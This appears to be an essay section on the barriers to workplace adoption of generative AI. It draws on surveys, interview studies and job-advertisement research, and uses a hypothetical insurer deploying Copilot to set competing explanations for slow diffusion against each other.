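In a US Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. This doesn't fit the view that rules block useful tools. It doesn't quite fit the view that the tools aren't good enough either, because many of these firms had probably never tried one.

Software developers know the tools much better, but few of those who avoid AI blame rules. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. About 20% didn't use AI, mainly because they lacked the skills or time, saw no need for it or thought the tools immature. Respondents also named security and privacy among the difficulties of using AI. There were only about 40 non-users, and the sample was not random.

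Employer restrictions came up more often in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, where about a third of workers mentioned them. Men were more likely than women to give this reason for not using ChatGPT, while women more often said they needed training. Men and women in the same job presumably face the same rules, so the answers may partly reflect which obstacles people notice or prefer to mention.

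People who have never tried a tool may not know what would stop them from using it. A claims analyst who has never asked for Copilot doesn't know whether the licence budget is spent, whether the insurer would allow medical reports in it, or whether it would summarise an injury correctly. If asked, the analyst might say they don't need it. After a month with the tool, the same person might complain about the rule on medical reports. Surveys of non-users therefore probably overstate lack of need and understate obstacles that people meet only later, such as data rules and the models' mistakes.

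For some firms, "not applicable" is a fair answer. A roofer with two employees may have little paperwork for AI to do. Researchers could find out what stops other firms from using AI by asking people who tried it and stopped, or by following employees from the day they request a tool.

### Who uses AI in 35 European countries

In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Golo Henseke of University College London studied which workers use AI when they have the opportunity. He analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. On average, 12% used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

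Henseke gave each occupation an exposure score based on how many of its jobs consist largely of tasks that a language model could speed up. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5% of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Each standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 10.1 percentage point increase in use. This fell to 4.9 points when he compared workers with similar skills, computer use, workplaces and industries.

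He then asked what made people in equally exposed jobs more likely to use AI. Three characteristics besides gender still mattered when he considered everything together:

| Characteristic | Extra increase in use for each standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| A degree or similar qualification | 2.7 points |
| More abstract tasks, such as solving problems (one standard deviation more) | 1.9 points |
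| More say in how the organisation works (one standard deviation more) | 1.6 points |

Having a say meant, for example, that managers consulted employees before setting objectives and involved them in improving how work was done. Freedom to choose the order and pace of one's own tasks made no separate difference. Working at a site with more than 100 people didn't either, though it had seemed to matter when Henseke looked at it alone. This supports the suspicion that differences in jobs and skills explain some of the apparent effect of workplace size.

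These results suggest that skills and the organisation of work matter, but they don't rule out that access matters too. An employee whose managers listen may also find it easier to get a licence or have a rule changed. The survey didn't ask about employer restrictions, so Henseke couldn't test this.

His comparison of countries is better evidence about data law. The GDPR applies in Romania, Portugal and Luxembourg alike, yet workers in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI in the first two. The law therefore can't be the main reason for the differences within the EU, although it could lower use everywhere, and national regulators may enforce it differently. The share of workers who use a computer almost all the time was a much better predictor of how strongly exposure led to use (a correlation of 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, the link between exposure and AI use was stronger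 where more workers had recently received training.

Henseke also examined whether AI had changed people's work. Users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. But when he compared occupations across countries, using a method meant to isolate the effect of AI, he found no clear effect on either. People whose jobs were already changing may have been more likely to try AI. The lack of a clear effect fits the view that reorganisation comes later, but it is weak evidence because the interviews took place when the models were much less capable.

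### Why people with access hold back

OpenAI's figures show large differences between people with the same access. A heavy user of ChatGPT Plus, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber. Among people who used paid ChatGPT Enterprise accounts at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning models and 12% had never used search.

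Price can't explain the difference between two people on the same plan. But administrators may have turned features off for some of the Enterprise users, and others may not have needed them. According to Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, these figures don't show that heavier use makes a company or country more productive.

Interviews give a better idea of what goes wrong. *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the chipmaker Intel and elsewhere, draws on interviews with 15 professionals in the US and Canada, including a radiologist, an accountant and an animator. It found that AI tools often missed the context needed for a useful answer. The radiologist, looking for possible diagnoses for a middle-aged man, sometimes got suggestions about children. A research analyst who asked about doctors in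 nuclear medicine got physicists with doctorates. After a biologist mentioned a laboratory technique once, ChatGPT kept recommending it in later conversations.

The professionals worked around these problems, but doing so took effort. Some kept a separate conversation for each project or client. Others asked only for a draft good enough to start from, such as an eight-sentence summary they could cut to two or three. Privacy concerns also limited what some were willing to type in, so a rule or worry about data could make the tool's answers worse.

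These barriers can make a model look weaker than it is by limiting what it can access. If the insurer turns off the connector to its claims system, Copilot can't see that a customer has already sent photographs, and it may draft a letter asking for them. The analyst would reasonably conclude that Copilot isn't very good. Turning on the connector would help, but Moss and colleagues warn that more data doesn't always solve the problem. Stored documents go out of date, and a model may mix up two clients with similar files.

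The researchers picked these 15 people from 235 volunteers partly because they used AI often. The interviews can therefore explain why people with access might limit what they do with AI, but not why others never start using it.

### How far do earlier technologies help?

Generative AI may already be spreading faster than desktop computers did in the mid-1980s. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that even advanced economies adopted earlier technologies decades apart from one another, and that countries quick to adopt one technology tended to adopt its successors quickly too.

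Something similar seems to happen within companies. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) used US job advertisements to study whether firms that adopted remote work during the pandemic later made more use of generative AI. To test whether remote work was the cause, he compared firms that faced more pressure to offer remote jobs, because other employers competing for the same workers offered them, with firms that faced less. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of remote jobs in 2021–22 raised the share of advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points. The effect was stronger in sectors such as finance and business services.

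Schubert attributes this to skills and systems that firms could reuse, including cloud software and security. Some of the same systems would probably make an AI tool easier to approve, so firms may be slow to change and slow to approve tools for the same reason. But job advertisements show which skills firms want, not how many employees use AI.

Electric motors may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because an AI agent might help the insurer redesign its claims process, while a motor can't help redesign a factory. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, though not instantly. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks the change could take a century, partly because society resists change more than it did in earlier eras and most people have seen few tangible new goods from AI.

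### If one firm removed every barrier

Even if the insurer bought a licence for all 1,000 staff, settled the contracts and data rules for every kind of document, and approved the tools and their connectors on the same day, it would still need to set standards for using AI and make clear who is accountable. Fortune (2025) argues that technologies spread when institutions do this and stall when individuals bear the risk. An analyst told only to "use whatever you like" might still avoid using AI on medical reports for fear of blame.

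Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Main cause of slow diffusion | Use in the first few months | Output in the first year | What would bring further gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and rules | Rises sharply, mostly among staff who had no licence or permission | Rises soon after use does | Little, since most of the gap has closed |
| Slow organisations | Rises for simple tasks, then levels off | Changes little | Years of changes to roles, training and responsibility |
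| Work not yet reorganised | May rise sharply | Flat, or lower while staff redesign processes | A new way of handling claims |
| Missing capabilities | Rises for what the models do well, then levels off | Rises a little | A better model, even if nothing else changes |

The trial that assigned Copilot licences at random comes closest to testing this. Fewer than half of the licence holders used Copilot in a typical week, and output didn't noticeably rise, which suggests that access wasn't the only obstacle. Use also varied widely between firms with the same product, so the model's limits can't fully explain the low use either, unless the work at those firms differed greatly. But the models were much weaker than today's, and the trial didn't remove every rule on data.

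The insurer could test the remaining explanations with a second experiment. After removing the barriers, it could give one group of analysts a better model, let a second redesign its work but keep the old model, give a third both changes, and leave a fourth as it was. If output rose in the group given only the better model, that would support Patel's explanation. If it rose only in the groups that redesigned their work, that would support David's and Brynjolfsson's.

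The explanations can also all be partly right. As a simplification, suppose

*share of staff who use AI regularly = share with access × share able and willing to use it × share whose work suits the model*

If each of the three shares is a half and they are independent, 12.5% of staff use AI regularly. Giving everyone access doubles this to 25%, a gain of 12.5 points. If a better model first made AI suitable for everyone's work, giving everyone access would raise use from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 points. As models improved, the same access barriers would therefore keep more people from using AI. The real gains from wider access would probably be smaller, because employers tend to give the first licences to the people most likely to use them.

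The value of faster approval also depends on how long everything else takes. A four-month review is less than 2% of the total time if AI takes 20 years to change how insurers work, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view would allow, but a sixth if it takes two years, which Amodei considers possible.
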